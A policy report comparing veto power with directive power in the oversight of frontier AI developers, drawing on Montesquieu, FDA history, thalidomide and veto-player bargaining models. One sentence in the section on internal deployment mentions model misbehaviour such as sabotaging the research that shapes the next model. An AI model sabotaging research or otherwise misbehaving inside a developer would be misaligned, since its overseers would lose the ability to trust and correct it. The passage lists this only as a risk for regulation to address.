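# Veto power and directive power in the oversight of AI development

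## What is the difference between a power to block and a power to direct?

An overseer of artificial intelligence (AI), whether a government agency or an international body, can hold two kinds of authority over the companies that develop it. A power to block lets the overseer stop something a company wants to do, such as train or sell a model. A power to direct lets the overseer decide what the company makes, what it is for and who receives it. The two powers serve safety in different ways and are open to different abuses, though people often call both "control".

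Suppose a company has finished a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and tests show that it can break into widely used software. A licensing board can refuse the release but do nothing more. The company then chooses whether to repair the model and apply again, offer something weaker, or give up. A ministry with the power to direct could order the company to make a version that keeps the hacking ability and deliver it to an intelligence service, even if the company never wanted to make that version. The board cannot obtain the model for anyone, though it can keep it from everyone, including hospitals and banks that would have used it to find their own weak points.

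The board holds veto power, which means it can refuse or stop a training run, release or use but cannot choose what happens instead. The ministry has the authority to decide what AI a developer builds, what it is for and who gets it, which is directive power.

A veto in this sense has to be binding, so an evaluator has no veto if a developer can still sell a model after the evaluator writes a damning report on it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They observe that independent evaluators of AI can currently examine and warn but have no authority to stop.

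Many rules fit neither definition. For example, a legislature may require every large developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and keep a working means of shutting them down. Such orders are safety duties. They are legally binding and govern how every covered developer must work, but they do not dictate what a developer makes or for whom.

Safety duties need a separate name because they are easy to confuse with directive power. If any order counted as direction, a rule about securing model files and a command to build a surveillance tool for one ministry would be the same kind of act. Evidence that safety requires the rule would then seem to support the command, and anyone who feared the command would have to oppose the rule. A duty that applies to all covered developers alike also gives an official little room to favour a friend or punish a critic, while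 an official who picks the company, the product and the customer has a great deal.

Existing safety duties are fairly light. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that require frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. As quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it allows developers that sign it to proceed with development, sale or use only if the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer makes that assessment, so this safety duty can require it to stop but does not by itself give anyone else a veto.

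### Montesquieu and Carpenter

The distinction between blocking and directing is much older than AI. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748, book XI, chapter 6), Montesquieu considered what share a hereditary nobility should have in making laws. He expected nobles to pursue their own interests where they could gain from corruption, as with taxation, and proposed that in such matters they should have the power to reject but not to resolve. In Thomas Nugent's translation, the power of resolving is "the right of ordaining by their own authority", or of amending what others have ordained, and the power of rejecting is "the right of annulling a resolution taken by another". French lawyers call these powers the *faculté de statuer* (enacting) and the *faculté d'empêcher* (preventing).

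Montesquieu distinguished the power to enact from the power to reject, and he counted amendment as enacting. By that test, a regulator who answers an application with "yes, if you redesign it for this purpose" has started to enact, even if the formal result is still a licence. Approval adds nothing to a veto, since Montesquieu treats it as a declaration that the holder will not use the right to reject. He wanted the monarch to have a veto over laws as a means of self-defence, but he thought liberty would be lost if the monarch could also enact them. He objected to the broader veto of the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could halt the execution of laws as well as their passage, and he blamed that wider power for "infinite mischiefs".

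*La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher* recounts a dispute among French jurists over whether a veto is a share in lawmaking. Raymond Carré de Malberg held that it is only a power of resistance, and that its holder stands outside legislation. Charles Eisenmann replied that Montesquieu plainly counts a monarch with a veto as a participant. Eisenmann's reading fits Montesquieu's text better, and the point also applies to AI. A board that will refuse every design except one has some influence over which design is built, although it has no authority to order it. How much influence it has is a question for veto-player theory, the part of political science that studies actors who must agree before a change can happen.

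In *Science and Politics at the FDA*, a 2010 interview in Pharmaceutical Executive, Harvard professor of government Daniel Carpenter drew a related distinction between three kinds of power held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Directive power is its ability to order companies to do things, as with inspections and manufacturing requirements. Gatekeeping power comes from its ability to veto a new prescription drug, which no one may market without the agency's approval. Conceptual power is its ability to shape the vocabulary and methods of medicine, as it did with the three-phase system of clinical trials.

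Carpenter uses "directive power" more broadly than the definition above. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, describes it in *Drug Kingpin*, his review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, as the ability to make a company or researcher do something or refrain from doing it. This includes ordering a company to clean a production line, which is a safety duty and does not determine which disease the company works on or which patients it supplies.

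Gatekeeping matches veto power more closely. It is veto power held at a point that every product must pass, and few agencies have it. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, contrasts it with the more common powers that apply only once a product is on the market, such as fines and the seizure of stock. Conceptual power is neither a power to block nor a power to direct, but a gatekeeper for AI would probably gain some of it, because whoever decides on applications also decides what counts as an adequate test. The history of drug approval is the best evidence of how much conceptual power a gatekeeper can gain.

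### Where a veto could fall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work on a frontier model into stages, which overlap in practice. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to adjust its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, alternating this with tests until it meets their specifications. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. The company may use the resulting system internally, offer it to customers, or both. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. Monitoring and updates continue after that.

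The internal stage can be long. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make it generally available.

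A veto works differently at each stage of development. An overseer who blocks a training run prevents a dangerous ability from existing, but has to decide from plans and forecasts because there is no model to test yet. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores a technical version of the veto, in which AI chips operate under an approved set of rules and switch to stricter ones when the approval expires. Any single approver could then effectively veto the whole industry. The paper suggests this may be desirable given the global stakes, but acknowledges that major states would probably not accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely.

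A veto over internal use would come later, when evaluators have a model to examine. A veto over release is the most similar to drug approval. After release, an overseer can still order a recall, which may work well for a model that runs on the developer's servers but will not retrieve weights that other people have already downloaded.

### Sorting the instruments

Most instruments that governments use or might use can be classified by whether the overseer refuses something, orders safe working methods, or chooses the product and who receives it. The last column shows where an instrument combines these.

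| Instrument | What the overseer can do | Form of power | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Refuse permission to train, use or release a model | Veto power | Yes, if conditions choose the product or its customers |
| Recall order | Take a model out of use after release | Veto power | Yes, if the order spares customers whom the overseer selects |
| Testing rule | Make every covered developer test and report | Safety duty | Yes, if a regulator then uses the results to refuse permission |
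| Procurement condition | Set terms for models that the government buys | Directive power over its own purchases | Yes, if refusing the terms costs a developer its other business |
| Compulsory production order | Make a developer build or supply a particular model | Directive power | No |
| State-run project | Choose the aims and users of a government's own model | Directive power | Yes, if the project denies other developers the means to train |

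A testing rule becomes approval regulation when a regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may proceed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval regulation as a licensing and certification framework that clears a product for development, production and marketing, and offers aviation as one model. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies. The agency can veto either one, but it cannot choose which aircraft a manufacturer designs.

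Licences are harder to classify as a power to block or a power to direct when they come with conditions. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology, Miller notes that the FDA gained power to dictate the wording of drug labels, to require further trials as a condition of approval and to impose risk programmes that can sharply limit a drug's sales. He counts these as additions to both the agency's directive power and its gatekeeping power. A condition that responds to the hazard, such as another trial, is closer to a safety duty than one that names the buyer.

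Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June 2026 that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities vetted by the federal government. Anthropic announced the same day that the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations. By blocking a general release in this way, the government also decided who could have the models in the meantime. It had not ordered either company to build anything, so it exercised only the part of directive power that concerns who gets the technology.

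A state-run project can block as well as direct. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people across most kinds of intellectual work. If the programme monopolised the necessary computing power, it could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else without passing a law against it or nationalising a company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies with priority access to the most advanced chips. It acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one, and calls for congressional and judicial oversight to prevent misuse.

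### Too weak, or too easily stretched

A veto may be too weak for safety. If the licensing board refuses the imagined model, it remains on the company's computers, where staff can keep using it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined frontier AI rules enacted or proposed in 2025. They found that one US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, provides for enforcement only when a company releases a system externally, no matter how capable its internal systems are. Internal systems often run with fewer safeguards than public ones, and some can read the company's code or launch training runs. They may also change continuously, leaving no obvious moment to refuse them. Delaney and colleagues list possible consequences of insider misuse or model misbehaviour, including theft of the weights and sabotage of the research that shapes the next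 model.

Moving the veto earlier would close part of that gap. The prospect of a refusal also gives a company that wants to sell its model a reason to make it safe. But a refusal does not itself secure a server or carry out a safety experiment. If those things have to happen whether or not the company wants a release, somebody must be able to order them.

The opposite worry is that a veto may become a power to direct. A company that has spent heavily on a model and cannot sell it without consent will be willing to make concessions to get it. Officials may then practise linkage, demanding something unrelated to the hazard in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, has warned against "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions".

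A government can hold a veto that no law establishes. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order stating that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a clause quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Later that month, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the outcome as de facto licensing, meaning that developers need government consent to release a model although no law requires a licence. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the other side of American politics, later reached the same judgement. Under such an arrangement, no licensing statute lists the grounds on which officials may refuse consent or forbids them to ask for something in exchange for it.

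## What does veto-player theory say an overseer can gain by refusing?

An overseer that can only refuse still affects what a developer proposes, because a developer that expects a refusal will ask for less. How much less depends mainly on who writes the proposal and on what happens if the two sides fail to agree. Political scientists have worked out these effects for presidents, legislatures and voters, and the same reasoning applies to a licensing board facing an AI company. In the simplest case, the side that makes the offer keeps the whole benefit of the deal, and the side with the veto ends up no better off than if it had refused.

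### Veto players, the winset and absorption

The standard account, *Veto Players* by the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002), defines a veto player as any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Some are established by a constitution, such as the House, the Senate and the president in the United States, and others arise from politics, such as the parties in a coalition government.

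Each veto player compares a proposal with the status quo and rejects anything it likes less. The outcomes that all of them prefer to the status quo form the winset, and if the winset is empty, nothing can change. Tsebelis remarks in a note that the players are really comparing the proposal with the default outcome, which is what happens if they fail to agree. For legislation, the default is usually the status quo, because the old law stays in force. For an AI model awaiting a licence, the default is that the company does not release it.

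Policy stability is the difficulty of moving policy far from the status quo. It increases when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when collective players such as parties are more united. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan failed while smaller changes later proved possible. The status quo lay between the positions of the House, the Senate and the president, so a large move in any direction would have displeased at least one of them. The European Union is the opposite case. Until 1987 the governments in its Council of Ministers decided by unanimity in practice, so each was a veto player. They then adopted qualified majority voting, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

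Counting veto players can mislead, because a new one changes nothing if its preferences lie among those of the existing players. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule. For example, suppose the players' preferences are points on a line, and each player accepts a proposal if it is closer to their own point than the status quo is. If the players at both ends of the group accept a proposal, so does everyone between them, including a newcomer.

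French presidents, for example, can refuse to sign government ordinances. This power makes no difference to policy when the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A new AI safety board would likewise change nothing if its members' preferences fell between those of the existing regulator and those of developers.

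The agenda setter is the veto player that makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the others, and it will pick the point in the winset it likes best. A larger winset gives it more to choose from, so control of the agenda matters most where policy stability is low. Tsebelis traces the contrast between proposing and refusing to Livy's history of Rome, in which the tribunes became objects of contempt because they had "only the right of protesting by their veto" while the other party held executive power. Montesquieu thought the tribunes' veto reached too far, but Livy complained that a veto without a share in government achieved too little.

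### A proposer and a voter who can only accept or refuse

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal worked out how much an agenda setter can extract. They imagined an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single figure to a vote. Voters cannot amend the figure. If a majority votes no, spending reverts to a level that the law fixes in advance.

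An official in this position does best by proposing the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fall-back, rather than the budget the typical voter wants. A worse fall-back therefore leads to a larger budget. In one illustration, a highway department asks three voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more they will approve, and if it is bad enough, they approve a bridge so expensive that all three would have preferred to spend less.

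Romer and Rosenthal saw a possible test in Oregon. The law there let school boards levy a certain amount without a vote, calculated from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending, plus 6 per cent a year. A district with little or no base had to win a vote every year, and its fall-back if voters refused was often zero. They predicted that these districts would, other things being equal, spend more than districts with a comfortable fall-back. For similar reasons, they doubted that zero-base budgeting would restrain federal agencies as its supporters wanted. Under this reform, then before Congress, legislators would reconsider each federal programme from nothing at least every five years. Few legislators would risk having no programme at all, and an agency could use that to win a bigger budget.

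An AI overseer is in the voters' position when a developer presents a finished model and the only alternative is to go without it. The more the overseer values having some version of the model, for use in hospitals or network defence, the more it will concede to avoid having none.

### The bargain on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose the possible outcomes for one AI model run from 0, where the developer does not release it, to 10, where the developer releases it with no safeguards. The points in between are releases with safeguards that weaken as the number rises. The developer wants 10 and the overseer wants 4. Each judges an outcome only by its distance from the point it wants, and if they do not agree, the result is 0.

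An overseer that has only a veto and wants a release at 4 gets 0 if it refuses. Since 0 and 8 are equally far from 4, the overseer will accept anything from 0 to 8, assuming that it says yes when it is indifferent. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives the general rule that a vetoer that wants *p* and faces a default of *q* below *p* accepts anything from *q* to 2*p* − *q*. The developer knows that the overseer will accept 8, so it offers 8.

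The veto has done some good, since without it the developer would have released at 10. But the overseer is exactly as far from its goal as it would have been after a ban, and the developer gets all the gains from their agreement.

If the overseer commits in advance to refusing anything above 5, the developer offers 5, because it prefers 5 to nothing. A lower ceiling would be even better for the overseer. If it could hold to a ceiling of 4, it would get 4.

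If the overseer makes the take-it-or-leave-it proposal itself, it proposes 4 and the developer accepts, again because 4 is better than 0. This power to propose is more than a veto but less than full directive power, since the developer can still decline and release nothing.

The last case reverses the default. The model is already out at 10, and any change needs the developer's consent. The overseer can propose 4 or 9, but the developer will refuse because it already has what it wants, so the winset is empty. Tsebelis points out that when no change is possible, it does not matter who controls the agenda. A power of recall would help the overseer, because it could then bring about 0 without the developer's consent, and bargaining would start from 0.

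| What the overseer can do | Default | Result | Distance from the overseer's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Refuse | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Refuse, with a believable ceiling of 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Make the proposal | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Propose a change after release, with the developer free to refuse | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Now suppose the default lies between these extremes. The law lets the developer release the model to a small group of vetted users without anyone's permission, which counts as 2 on the scale. The overseer now has something tolerable to fall back on, so it accepts nothing above 6, and the developer offers 6. If the default is 3, the developer offers 5. A total ban therefore produces the weakest safeguards of the three defaults, even though it looks like the toughest threat available to the overseer. Oregon districts with a fall-back of zero should have had the largest school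 budgets for the same reason.

Once the default passes 4, the veto only stops the outcome from getting worse for the overseer. If the default is 7, the overseer refuses anything higher, the developer refuses anything lower, and the release stays at 7.

A stricter overseer also gains less from the right to make the proposal. An overseer that wants 1 will accept nothing above 2, so writing the proposal itself would improve its result by only one point, compared with four for the overseer that wants 4. People who want very little AI released therefore have less reason to seek powers beyond a veto than people who want AI released safely.

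### Making a refusal believable

The ceiling of 5 is worth three points to the overseer, but announcing it is not enough to secure them. If the developer still offers 7, the overseer prefers 7 to the default, and the developer knows it. The overseer therefore needs some other reason to refuse the offer.

A statute can remove the overseer's discretion to give way by forbidding approval of any model that falls short of a fixed standard. But the overseer then cannot give way even when it should, for instance if the standard turns out to measure the wrong thing.

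Another reason is that being seen to agree can harm the overseer. Steffen Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, describes opposition parties that turn down policies they mildly favour because voters would credit the government for getting things done. He measures this reluctance with a "sacrifice ratio", the largest distance from its goal that a player will accept in a deal, divided by the distance between its goal and the status quo. In the example, an overseer that accepts 8 has a ratio of 4 divided by 4, or 1, while one that stops at 5 has a ratio of 1 divided by 4, or 0.25. If officials expect to suffer personally when a model they approved causes harm, their ratio will be low and developers will believe their threats to refuse without any formal pledge.

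An overseer can also gain when the developer is unsure what it wants. Cameron and McCarty consider a proposer that does not know whether it faces a moderate or a strict vetoer. Suppose the developer thinks the overseer might want 4 or might want 2.5. The stricter type accepts nothing above 5, so an offer of 5 is certain to pass, while an offer of 8 passes only if the overseer is the moderate type. Offering 8 is better for the developer if the chance of facing the strict type is below (4 − 2.5) ÷ 4, which is three in eight. If the developer thinks the chance is higher, it offers 5, and a moderate overseer gets nearly what it wants because the developer is mistaken about its views.

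This gives overseers a motive to seem stricter than they are. In the models that Cameron and McCarty review, a president may threaten to veto a bill that he would in fact sign, and Congress makes larger concessions after a threat. He may also reject an early bill that he prefers to the status quo to get better offers later. A licensing board that expects to rule on many AI models has the same incentive, and it is strongest for the first few. If the board acts on it, the public loses some releases that the board considered better than no release.

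The same review warns against judging a veto by how often it is used. If both sides know each other's preferences, the proposer never makes an offer that will be refused, so the veto goes unused even though it may have changed every proposal. A board that has approved every application may be powerless, or its veto may have led developers to change every application before submitting it. To tell which, one would have to know what developers would have released without the veto.

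A developer that is unsure what the overseer will accept can offer it a choice instead of guessing, as a prosecutor does by letting a jury consider manslaughter as well as murder. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2019) shows that offering a menu benefits a proposer with this uncertainty. An AI company could submit a restricted version and a fuller one together and let the board pick.

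The developer could also keep making new proposals after each refusal. This achieves nothing against a single vetoer whose preferences everyone knows. Cameron and McCarty report a proof that the proposer in that case makes the same offer however many rounds there are. Majority voting is more vulnerable to repeated proposals. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study an agenda setter who adapts each proposal to the result of the previous vote. If the range of possible policies is rich enough, the setter obtains her favourite outcome whatever the original default was. Different majorities can pass different steps, so most members might have rejected the final result at the start. A developer cannot do this to a single overseer that looks ahead, because every step needs that overseer's consent.

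### Refusing before and after seeing the proposal

What an overseer can gain by refusing also depends on when it refuses. Scholars of legislatures use "gatekeeping" for the power to keep a subject off the agenda, and contrast it with a veto over a finished proposal. The gatekeeping that Carpenter describes at the FDA is a veto in this sense, because the company has already submitted a specific drug.

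Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, explain why the difference is large. A committee of the US Congress can decline to send a bill to the full chamber, but once it sends one, other members can amend it into something the committee likes less than the existing law. Shepsle and Weingast call this getting "rolled", and cite Denzau and Mackay (1983) for the point. The power to withhold a bill is therefore purely defensive, and a committee that fears amendments may withhold bills it would like to see pass.

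A committee is much stronger if it also has a veto at the end of the legislative process. Shepsle and Weingast place that veto at the conference stage, when members drawn largely from the relevant committees settle the differences between the House and Senate versions of a bill. Other members anticipate the veto and vote against amendments they like if they know the committee would kill the amended bill and leave the old law in place. A House majority can force a bill out of committee with 218 signatures, but it seldom does, because the committee can still stop the bill in conference.

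Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005), in *Gatekeeping*, conclude that giving an actor an ordinary veto instead of a gatekeeping right (the right to keep an issue from being considered) can make some people better off without making anyone worse off. They also surveyed governmental institutions and found that formal gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent, although political scientists routinely assume them.

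In the 0-to-10 example, suppose the overseer can forbid the training run but has no say once the model exists. It knows that the developer, if allowed to train, will release at 10. That is six points from the overseer's goal, while 0 is only four points away, so the overseer forbids the run. If it could veto release instead, the developer could offer 7, which both prefer to 0. The early veto leaves both worse off because the overseer cannot hold the developer to any promise about safeguards.

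A veto over training still has a use, because a veto over release does not address the risks of internal use. But an overseer that holds only the veto over training will tend to use it more than it would like, while one that holds both can let training go ahead and still insist on safeguards before release.

### The same example with an abusive overseer

Suppose instead that the overseer is a minister with hidden assets, and that the model is good at tracing such assets and journalists are eager to use it. The minister wants 0, which is also the default, so no offer from the developer can improve on it. The minister therefore refuses every offer, whatever safeguards the developer adds. A bare veto is enough to suppress the model, and suppression is the only aim it can fully achieve.

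The default matters here too, because if the model is already released at 10 and the minister needs the developer's consent to withdraw it, the minister gets nothing. The same consent rule that left the careful overseer helpless protects the journalists from the corrupt one. A power of recall would let either overseer withdraw the model without that consent, so anyone designing it has to weigh both cases.

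A veto also lets a corrupt overseer favour one company over another. The overseer can approve one company's model at 8 and refuse a rival's at 5, and the favoured company gains a market without receiving an order or a subsidy.

A bare veto cannot bring about a product that nobody has proposed. Suppose the minister wants a system that identifies the journalists' sources. That system is not a point between 0 and 10, because the scale describes a different model. The minister can refuse the developer's own model for years, but will still get either what the developer offers or nothing. With directive power, the minister can order the system and the developer has to build it, so in Tsebelis's terms the developer is no longer a veto player.

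The worst result of a bare veto is that a product does not exist or does not reach the people who need it, and people could die if it is a medical product. Directive power is not limited to this kind of harm, because the overseer can choose any product that the developer is able to make. The example assumes that the minister cannot ask for the tracking system in exchange for approving the other model. If an overseer could bargain for unrelated favours, the veto would no longer be limited to this kind of harm either.

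### Which status quo does a veto protect?

Tsebelis argues that whether vetoes are good depends on the status quo, whereas people often praise or blame them simply for making change harder. Decisive government is good when the status quo is bad or when an outside shock, such as the 1970s oil crisis, disrupts something that was working, but a commitment not to interfere is better when the status quo is worth keeping, as with established civil rights. He calls this a tautology and is surprised at how often people overlook it.

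A veto preserves the status quo, and AI oversight has more than one. For a single unreleased model, the status quo is that nobody outside the company has it, and a regulator's veto preserves that. For the law, the status quo in many places is that developers need no permission, and the veto players in a legislature preserve that. A country with many legislative veto players will therefore find it hard to create a licensing board or to abolish an existing one. The theory predicts caution about new models where a licensing law already exists and inaction where there is none.

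Advances in technology can also change a policy's effect without any change to the policy itself. Suppose a law allows the release of any model that passes a fixed set of tests, and a typical release sits at 4 when the legislature writes the law. Models improve, users find ways round the safeguards, and after two years a release that passes the same tests sits at 7. The legal status quo is the same, but the actual one has moved three points towards what the developer wants. The overseer can use its veto to protect the rule's wording, but it cannot restore the level of safety the legislature intended if tightening the tests requires the consent of the developer or of legislators who share its view.

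Approvals that expire would solve part of this problem. When a licence lapses, the default returns to 0, and the developer has to make a new offer in light of what the model can now do. But a refusal fixes the position of only one model. Rival companies and foreign governments keep developing their own, and an overseer that has held one release at 0 may find that users have switched to another model at 10. The real default for the public is then closer to 10 than to 0, so the overseer gains less by refusing.

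### Objections to the theory

Howard Rosenthal, who helped to invent the model of the budget-maximising official, says in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it can make predictions only if one specifies the preferences of the proposer and the voters, the rules of the game, whether voters look ahead, and what everyone knows. He concedes that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The 0-to-10 example has all of that structure, since it assumes one scale, one offer, two players who each know what the other wants, and a developer that loses nothing by waiting.

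Preferences are the hardest item on the list to supply. Ganghof points out that nobody can measure them directly, so researchers infer them from behaviour, often the same behaviour they want to explain. An explanation based on vetoes will then fit almost any result. He cites a study of pension reform in which the British government, supposedly a single powerful player, made significant concessions. The study explained the concessions by splitting the government into several players. The same problem arises when an overseer approves a model at 8. The approval might reflect a weak veto, an official who wanted 8 all along, or new evidence that the safeguards were better than they looked.

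Ganghof also distinguishes the outcomes players want from the policies they favour to achieve them. A regulator and a developer may both want to avoid a catastrophe and still disagree about a release because they believe different things about the model. Those beliefs can shift quickly. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to Margaret Thatcher's. Tsebelis had attributed the speed of such changes to the small number of veto players, but Ganghof thinks the American cuts changed finance ministers' minds about what tax policy could achieve, so the number of veto players may have mattered little. An alarming incident or a striking test result could likewise change minds about AI policy, which would move the overseer's 4 or the developer's 10 rather than change the bargain between them.

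The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its influence would suggest. Tsebelis found that countries with few veto players passed significant labour laws more often, while countries with many passed more laws of little significance. Ganghof replies that the first result disappears without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. He regards the theory more as a coherent framework than as a set of testable claims. This report uses it as a framework too, to identify what to ask about an overseer's power, and the numbers in the example are illustrations, not estimates.

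The example also leaves out the effort needed to develop a good proposal. In it, the developer can produce a release at 4 as easily as one at 8, but real safeguards take research, and a company will do less of it if it expects a refusal. Hirsch and Shotts, in the American Journal of Political Science, model proposers who must invest in developing a policy. In their model, moderate veto players reduce that investment and very extreme ones end it. Somewhat extreme ones can increase it, leading proposers who dislike the status quo to develop moderate proposals of high quality. If this carries over to AI, a demanding overseer could get safer models than a lenient one, unless it is so demanding that developers stop trying.

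For a study of abuse, the theory's most serious omission is side payments, meaning rewards a player receives for consenting to something it would otherwise refuse. Tsebelis accepts that they occur but deliberately leaves them out. He argues that once players can trade support on one issue for favours on another, they will accept almost any outcome, which makes systematic analysis impossible. Ganghof agrees that the theory has to assume there are no side payments, because otherwise any number of veto players who care about different things could easily settle their disagreements. That assumption is especially doubtful in AI, where so much money can depend on a single approval.

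## How did a power to refuse drugs come to shape drug development?

The FDA gained its power over drug research in two steps. A 1938 law let it object to a new drug within a fixed period, and amendments in 1962 kept every new drug off the market until the agency approved it. Because a refusal can waste years of spending, companies began to plan their research around what they expected the agency to accept. Much of the effect of this veto over sales was therefore on experiments that companies ran long before they had anything to sell.

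### When silence meant approval

For its first three decades the FDA mostly policed false labels and contaminated products, and it could act only once a drug was on sale. In 1937 a company sold an untested liquid form of the infection drug sulfanilamide, and it killed more than 100 Americans. Reform bills introduced from 1933 onwards had stalled in Congress, and the FDA's own history of its drug laws attributes the passage of one in 1938 to outrage over the deaths. Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*, a former FDA employee's review of Carpenter's book, gives a slightly different account, in which the agency had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time and newspapers gave limited coverage to the deaths, most of which were among African-American men. In this account, public sympathy grew only after a government report described the death of a young white girl.

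The 1938 act required a company to show the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the application took effect automatically. Release was therefore the default, and the agency lost its veto over any drug it did not act on in time.

There was a real danger that the FDA's small staff would miss the deadline for objecting to a drug. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who joined in August 1960, recalls in an account on the FDA's website that only about a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs, several of them half-time. On the 59th day after each application arrived, someone would check that a letter had gone out if there was any cause for concern. Kelsey had heard that a drug once slipped through because nobody sent the letter. By 1962, the FDA had received 13,000 applications under the act, according to *Part III*,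 another chapter of the agency's history.

Reviewers could stretch the 60 days by declaring an application incomplete and listing what was missing, and the company then had to resubmit. They also broadened the legal test. The act covered safety and did not mention effectiveness, but the agency sometimes demanded proof of both for deadly diseases that already had a treatment. It reasoned that giving a patient a useless drug in place of a good one was unsafe.

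### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in 1956 as a sedative, and it was soon sold in more than 40 countries, where pregnant women also took it for morning sickness. On 12 September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Kelsey had been at the FDA for just over a month, and her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

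Kelsey says in the FDA account that all three reviewers found problems. The chemist, who read German, found mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might explain why large doses had not harmed them. Kelsey reviewed the studies on people and thought most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to science.

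Early in 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed painful and possibly permanent nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more evidence. She and her colleagues also wondered what months of exposure might do to a fetus, since several other drugs had recently turned out to harm unborn or newborn children. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and declined to do more studies, though it offered to put a warning on the label.

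Merrell pressed the FDA to approve the drug. Its representative telephoned repeatedly and explained that sedatives sold best at Christmas. Merrell also brought its investigators to a meeting, where some accused the agency of obstruction until someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy and nobody could show that it was. On 30 November 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Thousands of children around the world were born with severely shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, so the FDA never had to issue a final rejection.

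Kelsey did not foresee the limb defects, and says her objections were largely theoretical. She blocked the drug because nobody had shown it to be safe, and this protected against a harm that no one at the agency had imagined. If the law had required her to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, her only evidence would have been a letter about nerve damage, which Merrell was ready to address with a warning.

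The veto also applied only to sales, so companies could hand out unapproved drugs for testing with little supervision. Merrell gave the FDA a list of thirty or forty doctors who were studying thalidomide. The agency later learned that the company had supplied more than 1,000 doctors and told many of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Nearly 20,000 patients received the drug this way. The FDA identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to thalidomide. Kelsey attributes ten to the trial supplies and the rest to drugs obtained abroad.

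### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and patents, and a bill the FDA had helped draft was in trouble. In July 1962 the Washington Post ran a front-page story portraying Kelsey as the heroine who had kept a bad drug off the market. According to Asterisk, Carpenter found that Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments in October.

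Under the new law, a drug could not go on sale until the FDA approved it. The agency had 180 days to decide, or longer if its review required, and delay, which had previously helped the company, now worked against it. Applicants also had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies by qualified experts that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA gained closer supervision of trials, and most participants had to give informed consent. The final law left out Kefauver's provisions to control prices.

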